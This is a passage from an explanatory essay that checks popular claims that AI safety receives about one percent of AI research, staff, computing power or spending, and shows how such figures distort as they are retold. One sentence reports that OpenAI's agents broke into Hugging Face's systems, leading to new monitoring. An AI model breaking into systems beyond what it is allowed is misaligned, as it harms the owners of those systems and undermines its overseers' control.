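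The classifier also misses real safety articles, which partly offsets the false positives. If there were 12,000 false positives and the classifier missed a fifth of the real articles, the true share would be about 1.9 percent. If it missed a fifth but had no false positives, the true share would be about 3.1 percent. ETO's rounded totals, 30,000 out of 1.2 million, give 2.5 percent, so "2 percent" is a little low even before any correction.

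The evidence strongly supports the claim that safety is a small share of AI research. Safety articles would make up half of AI research only if there were 600,000 of them, twenty times as many as ETO found.

### What ETO counts as safety research

ETO defines AI safety research as work focused on ensuring that AI systems do what they are meant to do "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. This includes research on keeping systems aligned with human intentions, monitoring and controlling them, explainability (showing why a system reached a decision), bias, and robustness (coping with unfamiliar or hostile inputs). Papers on whether a credit-scoring program discriminates by race or on how to stop self-driving cars from hitting people would both count.

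ETO deliberately defined safety broadly. The prominent groups of safety papers it found covered themes such as algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a system learns from. Anyone who takes the 2 percent figure to mean work on preventing an AI takeover will therefore greatly overestimate that work's share of AI research.

The definition also leaves out some work that people worried about existential risk would want to include. Research agendas don't normally count. Public policy research is unlikely to count even when it discusses AI safety, so a paper proposing a treaty to slow AI development would probably be excluded, although the paper on credit scores is included. Work on indirect effects, such as whether widespread use of AI might destabilise governments, doesn't count either.

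In an earlier Georgetown study, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a narrower definition of safety research. They included only technical work on robustness, interpretability, and reward learning (teaching a system what people want instead of writing down a goal for it). They used keywords to find 42 candidate groups of papers that cite one another, read samples, and kept eight groups containing 15,197 papers. That is about half of ETO's 30,000, although the years differ and the eight groups include some irrelevant papers. The largest group, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a system, such as a stop sign with stickers that make a car's software read it as a speed limit sign.

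Semafor pointed out that ETO's parent centre had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy. A funder that wants more safety research could benefit from a low count, but ETO's broad definition raises the count, so there is little sign that the money influenced the result.

ETO includes only articles with an English title or abstract, and it can't count research that companies and armies keep private. Its sources also take time to add new articles, so the latest two years in any edition may be incomplete.

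### Country shares and a possible source of "one percent"

Along with the worldwide 2 percent, Semafor reported shares for the two largest producers of AI papers, the United States and China. Of 172,621 AI papers that American authors published between 2017 and 2021, 5 percent were about safety. China's share was 1 percent.

The Chinese figure is one possible origin of the popular claim that safety is one percent of AI, but there is no direct evidence for this. The figure's meaning would also have had to change a great deal, because it describes English-language papers from one country, while Hinton's version of the claim is about company investments.

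In 2026, ETO extended its data to cover 2019 to 2024, as ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* explains. The new pages give totals for each country and that country's share of the world, which is enough to work out a worldwide figure. ETO lists 11,829 American safety articles, 21 percent of the total. For AI as a whole, ETO lists 459,932 Chinese articles, 25 percent of the total. So:

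11,829 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 56,000 safety articles

459,932 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 1.84 million AI articles

56,000 ÷ 1.84 million ≈ 3 percent

The same pages give a safety share of 4.5 percent for the United States, 1.5 percent for China, and 1.2 percent for India, the third-largest producer of AI articles.

Comparisons between editions need care. American authors contributed to 40 percent of safety articles in ETO's first count, 30 percent in the second and 21 percent in the third. Growth in other countries may explain some of that fall, but ETO also changed its data. According to *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, ETO corrected millions of records of where authors worked, which lowered some countries' totals. It also dropped a commercial source, losing about 7 percent of publications, though it found little effect on overall figures.

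### Papers at the leading conferences

Researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI behind today's systems, publish much of their most prominent work at three annual conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A 2026 count covered all 55,794 papers that these conferences had accepted since 2019. A language model sorted each paper into one of four categories based on its title and abstract. The categories were AI safety, meaning risks from the most advanced systems and from systems with the wrong goals; fairness and ethics; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; and general capabilities.

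| Year | Safety share | Safety papers among all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 of 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 of 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 of 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 of 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 of 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 of 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 of 12,249 |
| 2026 | 8.3% | 999 of 11,979 |

The 2026 row leaves out NeurIPS, which meets in December. This probably has little effect on the percentage, since the three conferences have similar safety shares.

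The definition is narrower than ETO's, but it still includes work that many people wouldn't regard as pure safety research. Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers over the whole period, followed by alignment training with 457. Alignment training can also improve a product, and removing it would lower safety's share for the period from 4.2 to about 3.4 percent. Only nine papers concern control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm.

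The early percentages rest on very few papers. The 2019 count was only nine, so nine more would have doubled the share. The boundary between categories is also unclear, and a model's classifications based only on abstracts depend on how authors describe their work. Some of the rise could come from authors mentioning safety in abstracts where they wouldn't have in 2019, but that is unlikely to explain most of an increase from 9 papers to 999.

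A good deal of safety research does not appear at these conferences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) note in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to it, and that researchers often discuss new work in preprints and on blogs. A rising share of safety papers at these conferences may therefore partly reflect researchers submitting work they would once have posted online.

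Much of the growth came from people outside the established safety field. The count checked papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found links for five of the nine papers from 2019, but for only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available. It missed an estimated tenth or so of the links, too few to change the pattern.

### What AI companies publish

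Safety's share is higher in counts of company publications. In ETO's data for 2019 to 2024, safety made up about 9 percent of IBM's AI articles and 7 percent of Microsoft's. In *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moore and colleagues (2025) looked at leading institutions, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and classed 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI (about 12 percent) as safety and reliability research.

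In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke examined whether safety's share of research was rising or falling at the leading companies. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, all from 2025 or earlier. He used a language model to identify safety research by title, then fitted a curve to each company's results. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at DeepMind, but to Finke's surprise, it had fallen sharply at Anthropic.

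A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* suggested that the fall appeared because Finke hadn't searched Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company posts much of its safety work. Finke agreed that he would need to produce a second version. With so small a sample, an omission like this can change the result substantially. For example, if 30 of the 86 Anthropic posts were about safety, the share would be 35 percent, and adding 40 safety posts from the alignment blog would raise it to 56 percent.

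Other commenters objected that companies publish very little of the work that makes their best models more capable. If a company keeps most of its capabilities research secret but publishes its safety research, safety will look like a much larger part of its work than it is. DeepMind also publishes a lot of research in other sciences, which lowers safety's share of its publications for reasons unrelated to its language models. Finke himself thought the greatest weakness was that he counted short posts and major papers equally.

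### Why the counts disagree

The counts range from under 1 percent to about 12 percent because they differ in what they call safety, where they look and which years they cover:

| Count | Years | Meaning of safety | Papers searched | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, first count | 2017–2022 | Broad | English-language AI articles | 2–2.5% |
| ETO, latest data | 2019–2024 | Broad | English-language AI articles | About 3% |
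| Three conferences | 2019–2022 | Narrow | Accepted papers | 0.7% |
| Three conferences | 2019–2024 | Narrow | Accepted papers | 1.9% |
| Three conferences | 2026 | Narrow | Accepted papers, without NeurIPS | 8.3% |
| Strauss and colleagues | Up to 2025 | Safety and reliability | Generative AI papers from leading institutions | 12% |

For 2019 to 2024, ETO's broad definition gives about 3 percent and the conference count gives 1.9 percent. Different definitions probably explain most of the gap. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,780 papers on AI safety and 1,770 from the two main conferences on AI ethics. Neither set is complete, but their similar sizes suggest that a definition covering both fields could easily double the count.

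The share of papers about safety also depends on where the papers come from. ETO's AI articles include many applications of existing methods. About a tenth of them concern medicine, for example, and a paper on using AI to read X-rays is unlikely to be about AI safety. The three conferences concentrate on how AI systems work, so a smaller proportion of their papers are on subjects unrelated to safety.

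The year makes the largest difference. The conference count uses the same definition and method throughout, and safety's share in it was more than eight times as large in 2026 as in 2022. Totals that cover several years hide such changes. Safety's share of all the conference papers since 2019 is 4.2 percent, half the 2026 figure.

### From papers to money

Safety's share of AI papers is a poor guide to its share of spending. In 2025, safety accounted for 6.1 percent of papers at the three conferences. The middle estimate of safety spending that year was $1.0 billion, while the four largest technology companies had capital spending of about $410 billion. On those figures, safety received about 0.2 percent of the combined total, or 0.7 percent if only a third of the capital spending went towards more powerful AI. Safety's share of papers was roughly 8 to 25 times its share of spending.

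Safety's share of papers is larger than its share of spending mainly because a data centre can cost billions of dollars without producing a single paper. Companies also keep their most valuable capabilities research secret, which widens the gap. Counting university salaries would narrow it slightly, since many academics write safety papers without a grant from a safety funder. But even if each of the 804 conference papers from 2026 with no known link to a safety organisation cost $100,000, that would add only $80 million to safety spending. Safety's shares of staff and computing power differ from both its share of papers and its share of spending.

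Retellings of ETO's figure often lose this distinction. Two days after Semafor's report, DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) changed the 2 percent to "less than 2%", although ETO's totals imply slightly more than 2 percent. The article also described the figure as a share of "the industry's research focus", but companies write only a small part of this research. In ETO's latest data, the ten companies with the most safety articles contributed to at most 1,800 of the 56,000. The article ends by saying that the study called for universities, governments, companies and funders to invest more effort and money, but ETO made no such recommendation.

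The wiki page *Safety Research & Resources*, the source of the 10,000 to 1 ratio, states that "only 1-3% of AI publications concern safety issues". This correctly describes the figure as a share of publications, and the range happens to include all of ETO's results. But the line appears in a list about spending on capabilities and safety, directly below two comparisons of money, so a reader could easily repeat it as a share of funding.

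Even people who correctly describe the figure as a share of research papers often leave out the years it covers. ETO wrote in the present tense that safety "comprises only 2%" of AI research, though the figure was an average for 2017 to 2022. Over that period, the yearly number of safety articles grew by 315 percent and the number of AI articles by 121 percent, so safety's share in 2022 was about 1.9 times its share in 2017. Nobody has published a worldwide count for 2026. A speaker could accurately say that about 3 percent of English-language AI articles from 2019 to 2024 dealt with safety, broadly defined, or that about 8 percent of papers at two leading conferences did so in 2026.

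## Safety as one percent of people, computing power and company effort

Geoffrey Hinton's 99-to-1 split originally referred to people. He described it on stage in June 2023 at Collision, a technology conference in Toronto. *Godfather of AI*, a write-up by the conference's organiser, Web Summit, quotes him as saying that there were "99 very smart people trying to make [AI] better" and only one working on how to keep it from seizing control. He added, "And maybe you want it more balanced."

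Hinton almost certainly meant this as an illustration. He gave no source, the two numbers add up to a round hundred, and nobody has counted the very smart people in AI. In an interview from about the same time, he made the same point without a number. According to the University of Toronto, he said that far more people work on improving AI than on keeping it under control, particularly at big technology companies. If he had known of a measured ratio, he would probably have mentioned it there.

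By 2026 Hinton was using the same split for corporate investment. The numbers can be used for either subject because they are a way of saying "hardly any". They are unlikely to be exact for both, since the people who train the largest models use far more chips than most of their colleagues.

### The 30 to 1 gap

Three months before Hinton's remark, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, gave a much smaller ratio in their talk *The AI Dilemma*. In an unofficial transcript, they describe "a 30 to 1 gap" between people "building and doing gain of function research" on AI and people who work on safety. The center's page about the talk dates it to 9 March 2023 and reports 3.6 million views.

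In virology, gain-of-function research means experiments that give a germ new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Applied to AI, the term suggests people who push the most advanced systems forward, a much smaller group than everyone who works with AI. The speakers didn't define the group further or name a source aloud. The Center for Humane Technology says it based the talk on concerns that people inside AI laboratories had shared with it. The ratio may have come from one of those conversations, in which case outsiders can't check it.

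### How many people work on safety

The best headcount for testing these ratios, from September 2025, found about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and about 500 in other safety work, such as policy research and campaigning. Two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one full-time equivalent. The same author had estimated 300 and 100 for 2022.

The author searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then visited their websites to estimate how many people worked there. For many of the policy groups, the author also guessed what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety. The technical list has 70 entries, including a few groups that have since closed, and the other list has 45. Apart Research appears twice on the technical list, with 10 workers in one entry and 40 in the other.

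The entries for AI companies look low. The technical list has 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, or 90 altogether. Yet one OpenAI safety team still had about 25 members when the company disbanded it in May 2024, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI don't appear at all. The list of policy workers includes some at OpenAI and DeepMind but none at Anthropic. If the four companies on the technical list had five times as many safety researchers as it shows, the technical total would rise from about 620 to 980.

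Readers of the count objected, more basically, that it covers people at AI safety organisations and misses safety researchers elsewhere. One commenter knew of many in universities and suggested looking at Chinese research institutes as well. The author accepted the point about universities. The count of conference papers supports that point, because more than four fifths of the 2026 safety papers that could be checked had no known link to a safety organisation.

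Some entries, however, are too high. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge pointed out that the centre's entry of 25 people included work on ethics and the humanities, and thought that perhaps a quarter of it concerned risks from advanced AI. But a few entries like this can't offset the omission of whole universities and companies, so the true total is probably well above 1,100.

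### The share of people

Nobody has made a similar list of capabilities researchers. The wiki page behind the 10,000 to 1 spending ratio estimates that there are 30,000 to 100,000 worldwide, but even that range depends on who is included. It would be smaller if it covered only the people who design and train the most advanced models, and far larger if it included every programmer who adds a chatbot to a product.

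The table uses both ends of the wiki's range. For safety, it uses the technical workers alone, then the full count, then twice the full count to allow for people the author missed. The percentages are safety's share of the two groups combined.

| Safety workers | Against 30,000 capabilities workers | Against 100,000 capabilities workers |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.0% (50 to 1) | 0.6% (167 to 1) |
| 1,100 | 3.5% (27 to 1) | 1.1% (91 to 1) |
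| 2,200 | 6.8% (14 to 1) | 2.2% (45 to 1) |

In the middle row, which assumes 1,100 safety workers, the low estimate of capabilities workers gives a ratio of 27 to 1, close to what Harris and Raskin said, and the high estimate gives 91 to 1, close to what Hinton said. The estimates are too rough to show which ratio is more accurate, but they rule out near-equal numbers, since even the lowest ratio is 14 capabilities workers to every safety worker.

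The first row is the most consistent in one respect, because it compares technical staff with technical staff. The other 500 safety workers include campaigners and policy analysts. A comparison that includes them should arguably also include the AI companies' lobbyists and marketing departments, which the wiki's range probably leaves out.

Both remarks date from 2023, when fewer people worked on AI safety. With the 400 safety workers estimated for 2022, a ratio of 30 to 1 would mean 12,000 people building AI. That is well below the wiki's range, but it could be about right for the smaller group Harris and Raskin seem to have had in mind. A ratio of 99 to 1 would mean about 40,000, which is within the range. Hinton's illustration was therefore a reasonable guess for all AI safety work, but he spoke only of stopping AI from taking over, and not all of those 400 people were working on that.

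### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

Computing power is another measure of effort, and it may be a better one for AI companies because chips are among their largest costs. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised to give this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years.

OpenAI's promise is often shortened to 20 percent of its computing power, which is a bigger promise than the company made. The promise covered 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and AI companies have been adding chips very quickly. Suppose a company has 100 chips in 2023, promises 20 of them to safety, and triples its stock every year. Those 20 chips would be about 7 percent of the total in 2024, about 2 percent in 2025 and less than 1 percent in 2026. OpenAI could therefore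 have kept its promise in full and still ended up with near one percent of its computing power going to safety.

The promise may have been even smaller. One person familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until the last year. In the example above, 5 percent a year would be 5 chips, or about 0.2 percent of the company's chips by 2026.

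Kahn reported, citing half a dozen sources, that the team never received anything near the promised amount, however the promise is interpreted. OpenAI set its computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. But Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, complained publicly when he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after Sutskever and other board members tried to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, but one said the team had been short of chips from the beginning.

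Two years later, the reporters Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a figure for what the team received. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes their article, which came out that April. According to Tech Brew, they found that the team got only around 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. The age of the chips matters because a newer chip can do several times as much work. If the team had 2 percent of the chips and each was half as fast as the average, it had about 1 percent of the computing power.

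This is the closest thing to a reported figure of one percent for effort inside a company. It covers only one team, though, and OpenAI had other people working on safety, including those who tested its models before release. A figure for OpenAI as a whole would have to include their share of the company's chips.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic has since published an estimate for all its safety work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing power, how much of their research AI does, and how closely people oversee it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic chose computing power partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

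Safety took about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Other research therefore used about 16 times as much computing power as safety. This figure is much more reliable than a ratio quoted in a talk, because Anthropic can track how its own chips are used. But it covers only about a week, and a large training run that started or finished in that week could have changed the share considerably.

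The 6 percent is also a share of research and development, so it leaves out the computing power used to serve customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for how companies could report their computing, gives an invented example of a company that uses 64 percent of its computing power for capabilities research and 4 percent for other research. Most of the rest serves customers or sits idle, and another 4 percent runs programs that check for misuse. The other research is about 6 percent of all research, close to Anthropic's figure, but only 4 percent of the company's total computing power. Counting the misuse checks as safety would raise that to 8 percent.

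Dean and Larsen would count anything that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also makes a model safer. They think auditors using extra checks could keep the error in such reports to about 6 percent, even if a company tried to mislead them. If that means 6 percent of all the company's computing power, the possible error is as large as Anthropic's entire safety share.

Safety's share of computing power may also understate its share of effort. Anthropic noted with its figures that the two shares aren't directly comparable, because safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). For example, if 15 of a company's 100 researchers work on safety, and each of them uses a third as much computing power as each of the others, safety has 15 percent of the researchers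 but only about 6 percent of the computing power.

In August 2026, OpenAI reported that new monitoring of its riskiest work, introduced after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If the monitoring covered a quarter of OpenAI's computing, it would add 5 percent to the company's total. The extra computing power goes to running the monitoring and need not support any safety research. The figure is unrelated to OpenAI's 2023 pledge, but the two are easy to confuse because both can be described as putting "20 percent of compute" towards safety.

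### Targets

Some of the percentages are proposals for future spending. In late 2023, two dozen researchers, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, or at least $1 for every $2 spent on other AI research and development.

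Anthropic's share of computing power would have to be more than five times as large to reach a third. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because a research budget also pays salaries, and "ethical use" could include work on bias or privacy that Anthropic may not have counted. But those differences don't easily explain such a wide gap.

Other proposals set targets for computing power directly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants companies to reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect, according to Gan. Dean and Larsen illustrate a slowdown with a company that cuts capabilities research from 66 to 20 percent of its computing power, with 51 percent going to customers. These numbers are hypothetical examples of what a company might report under their scheme.

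### Whether "one percent" has a single origin

There is no sign that the popular versions of "one percent" all come from one source. In 2017 a commenter guessed that AI research got about 100 times as much funding as safety research. Hinton gave his ratio of 99 to 1 in 2023, and nothing connects it to that guess. Georgetown put the figure at 1 percent for Chinese research papers in 2024, and in 2026 the New Yorker reported 1 to 2 percent for OpenAI's team. These are two offhand ratios, a count of papers and a report from inside a company, and they describe four different things.

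Hinton probably did the most to popularize the one percent figure, because he is famous and has repeated it. It has lasted because it is round and never very far from the truth. Safety received roughly 0.2 percent of AI spending in 2025, if all the big technology companies' capital spending counts, and made up between 0.6 and 7 percent of the people working on AI. It used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research computing in one week of July 2026 and accounted for about 8 percent of papers at leading conferences in 2026. Unless the measure is named, "one percent" could be too high by a factor of five or too low by a factor of eight.

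## How figures change in retelling

A figure can change as it spreads even if everyone who repeats it is honest. The best evidence comes from research on scientific papers, whose writers have to name their sources. Podcasts and news articles have fewer safeguards, so their error rates are probably higher, though nobody seems to have measured those rates for spending comparisons.

### How one belief spread through 242 papers

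Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied a belief about inclusion body myositis, a disease that weakens the muscles. Many specialists thought that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, which also builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the muscle. Greenberg searched PubMed, an index of medical research, for every English-language paper that addressed the belief. He found 242 and mapped the 675 citations used in them to support their statements.

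The main evidence came from ten papers reporting experiments. Four supported the belief, all from one laboratory. The other six, including two from the same laboratory, weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94 percent of the citations to this evidence, more than 20 times as many per paper as the other six. Later authors ignored those six, and nobody published a rebuttal of them.

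Review articles, which summarise other people's research, did much to spread the claim. Greenberg traced every chain of citations and found that 63 percent ran through a single review that contained no new data. Some authors also changed what their sources claimed. The laboratory had suggested that the protein might build up before other damage appears, but later papers stated this as fact and cited the suggestion as proof. Of 37 citations about this timing, nine led to papers that didn't discuss it. Greenberg calls these dead-end citations, and the attribution of the 10,000 to 1 ratio to Stuart Russell looks rather like one.

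Greenberg also obtained nine grant proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded. Eight contained similar distortions, and some applicants used them to argue for funding. People who quote spending comparisons are often asking for money too, so they have a similar reason not to check closely a number that helps their case.

Greenberg examined only how the belief spread, not whether it was true, and he chose a single claim from his own specialty. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects* found a milder bias in research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Papers reporting harm were 1.5 times more likely to be cited than papers that didn't.

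### How often papers misstate their sources

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 quotations in medical papers. A quotation here is any claim that a paper attributes to a source, even in paraphrase. The review estimated that 16.9 percent of quotations were wrong and 8.0 percent were seriously wrong, which usually means the source didn't support the claim at all. The error rate varied widely between studies and has shown no sign of improving since researchers began measuring it in the 1980s.

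Ten years earlier, the same two researchers had reported a much higher rate of 25.4 percent, based on 28 studies, in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015). Nearly all of the apparent one-third fall in the error rate comes from the denominator. Many of the original studies divided the number of errors by the number of items in the reference list, although authors often cite the same item more than once. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) put the average at 1.66 citations per item. If a set of papers has 100 references, cites them 166 times and contains 20 errors, the errors amount to 20 percent of references but only 12 percent of quotations.

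Estimates of how often papers misquote their sources vary with the method used, which makes the estimates themselves easy to misquote. Mogull calculated errors as a share of quotations and got 14.5 percent from 15 studies. When Baethge and Jergas applied their newer method to the 28 older studies, the rate fell from 25.4 to 17.0 percent, almost exactly the same as their new estimate.

An error rate of 8 percent may sound tolerable, but errors accumulate. If every retelling had an independent 8 percent chance of introducing a serious error, about a third of claims would contain one after five retellings:

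1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 0.34

Some errors start with the original authors. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* followed 41 medical trials from the scientific article to the press release and the news. In 17 of them, the researchers' abstract made the treatment look better than the results justified, and 16 of the 17 press releases repeated the exaggeration. Of the 24 press releases based on accurate abstracts, only three exaggerated. Ord likewise broadened the ice cream claim himself before any journalist repeated it.

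### A correction that was also wrong

In *Academic urban legends* (2014), the Norwegian anthropologist Ole Bjørn Rekdal traced the popular story that people wrongly think spinach is rich in iron because somebody in the 1930s misplaced a decimal point, making the iron content look ten times too high. This supposed correction was itself a myth. A researcher who looked for the misplaced decimal point couldn't find it, according to *Are 72 % of all Norwegian doctors depressed?* (2013), an editorial in a medical journal. Cognition and Culture's *Cow-tipping, and the strange performativity of ‘scientific studies’* credits Rekdal with following the story almost back to its first appearance.

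Rekdal writes in his abstract, reprinted in Cognition and Culture's *Has a decimal point error misled millions*, that the decimal point error "appears to have misled millions". His article debunks this claim, so anyone who cites the article after reading only the abstract will spread the myth further.

Rekdal attributes this to many academics copying citations from one another without opening the sources. A University of Bergen announcement of one of his lectures describes the practice as time-saving and hard or impossible to expose. His case study can't establish how common the practice is, but it shows that people who debunk a figure also need to trace their own sources.

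In *Scientific telephone*, Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024) traced an estimate of how much of the Earth lichens cover to a 1987 publication that gave no evidence for it. They found the estimate 37 times in popular media and in 76 academic articles, which other researchers had cited 4,125 times in total. Some writers had changed the number or its context.

### The transatlantic flight

On 18 March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". She was cautious, introducing the comparison with "it appears" and referring to "a rough estimate of how these companies are staffed".

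Olson's figures are behind Bloomberg's paywall, but Mentat's short commentary *Safety's rounding error* reports them. By her count, about 373 people worked full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. That is 3.4 percent, or one safety worker for about every 28 other employees, including sales staff and lawyers. Mentat notes that the counting method is undisclosed and that "safety" could cover jobs from alignment research to policy. Writers who repeat the figure therefore have no way to reproduce the count.

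Olson had used more traceable figures in a column reprinted by the Taipei Times (2022). She reported about 100 full-time safety researchers at the major AI laboratories in 2021 and about 300 researchers working full-time on AI safety in 2022, and credited both numbers to the annual *State of AI* report.

Five days after the 2026 column, another site published Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight*. The claim had changed in several ways:

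| | Olson, 18 March | Mentat | Intelligibberish, 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | People focused on making AI safe, estimated from company staffing | Full-time safety staff at four companies | "Every AI safety researcher" in the headline, everyone in the industry who works to prevent catastrophic harm in the text |
| Certainty | "Appears", "might", "rough estimate" | "Roughly", but also "counted" and "would fit" | "Could" in the headline, then "Easily" |
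| Number of safety workers | About 373, according to Mentat | About 373 | None |

The largest change is in scope. An estimate for a few companies became a claim about every researcher, including those at universities, nonprofits and government institutes. The kind of work also changed. Olson mentions AI's errors and its effects on mental health, while Intelligibberish refers only to catastrophic harm. Its article also calls the comparison "the conclusion Olson reached", a strong description of something that might be true on a rough estimate.

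Olson's opening sentence made the change of scope easy because, on its own, it seems to cover everyone in the world who works on AI safety. Only the sentences after it make clear that she means company staff. She also moves from headcounts to money when she compares "investment into safety-oriented roles" to a rounding error, a comparison that staff figures alone can't support.

Intelligibberish has a section called "The Numbers Tell the Story", but it never gives the number of safety workers. It reports that OpenAI disbanded a seven-person team in February 2026, and a reader could easily mistake those seven for most of the company's safety staff, which Mentat puts at about 200. Intelligibberish also gives Anthropic about 1,500 employees, though Olson put the number at roughly 2,000 in a column that February, quoted in englundmacro's *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026).

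### Machine-written summaries

*The Guard Dog and the Fortune Teller*, another article on the same site, Intelligibberish, has a section titled "What the Humans Should Be Worried About". The heading may be a hint that an AI system writes for the site, or it may be a joke. Readers increasingly can't tell, but who wrote a page matters less for tracing a figure than whether the page keeps the conditions attached to it.

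Short summaries tend to leave out the conditions attached to a figure. About 50 percent of OpenAI's safety staff left in 2024, according to a summary labelled as a language model's in the data behind *AI Lab Safety Culture*, a page in the online AI risk reference work Longterm Wiki. The page's full text adds that this means 14 of about 30 people. Without those numbers, a reader might apply the 50 percent to the roughly 200 safety staff in Mentat's commentary and conclude that about 100 people had left. The summary of the 10,000 to 1 ratio also left out the words "public sector".

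A summary also gives the next writer something to cite. If one site repeats Olson's comparison, a second summarises the first and a chatbot draws on both, one rough estimate may seem to have three sources. Review articles multiplied the apparent sources for the belief about muscle disease in a similar way, but a language model can produce a summary in seconds.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a European Broadcasting Union (EBU) project, is one of the largest recent tests of how AI systems handle sources. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU reported significant problems in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing was seriously flawed in 31 percent, with missing, misleading or wrong attributions, and 20 percent had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated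 information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers.

Those systems are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. A more recent test by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found milder problems. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods that the more sensitive questions touched on. But some chatbots presented old figures as current, attributed claims inconsistently, or described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Spending comparisons are subject to the same kinds of errors in date, attribution and scope. Neither test used spending figures, so the error rates for those could differ.

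A correct link helps only people who open it. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that just one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Baethge and Jergas think AI could make misquotation more common by repeating errors in the text it learns from, or less common by helping editors check references.

### How to trace a figure

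A reader can trace most figures in six steps, shown here on the flight comparison.

1. Write down the claim exactly as it appears, and note what is missing. The headline covers every AI safety researcher and gives no number or date.
2. Follow the links back to the earliest source, and read that source instead of a summary of it. Intelligibberish names Olson and the date of her column, so this takes one step. Other pages that rely on the column don't count as further evidence.
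3. Look for the number and the method. Mentat supplies the number, 373, which a careful writer would describe as second-hand. The method remains unknown.
4. Compare the wording of each version for changes in scope, unit, date, certainty and attribution. Here the scope grew from company staff to every researcher, and "might" became "easily".
5. Redo the arithmetic and look for an independent count. On a plane with 400 seats, the margin is 400 ÷ 373, or about 1.07, so the comparison would fail if Olson had missed just 28 people. The 1,100 or so safety workers worldwide in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* would need three such planes. That count has only 90 technical safety staff at four large AI companies, so Olson must have used a much broader definition of safety work or found many people whom the analysis missed.
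6. Rewrite the claim so that it covers only what the evidence supports. For example: "In March 2026, a Bloomberg columnist estimated that about 370 people worked full-time on safety at four leading AI companies, or 3.4 percent of their staff."

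## Whether a comparison shows that too little is spent

People rarely bring up ice cream or McDonald's just to pass on a fact about budgets. They want the listener to conclude that the world should spend more on safety. Written out, the argument is short:

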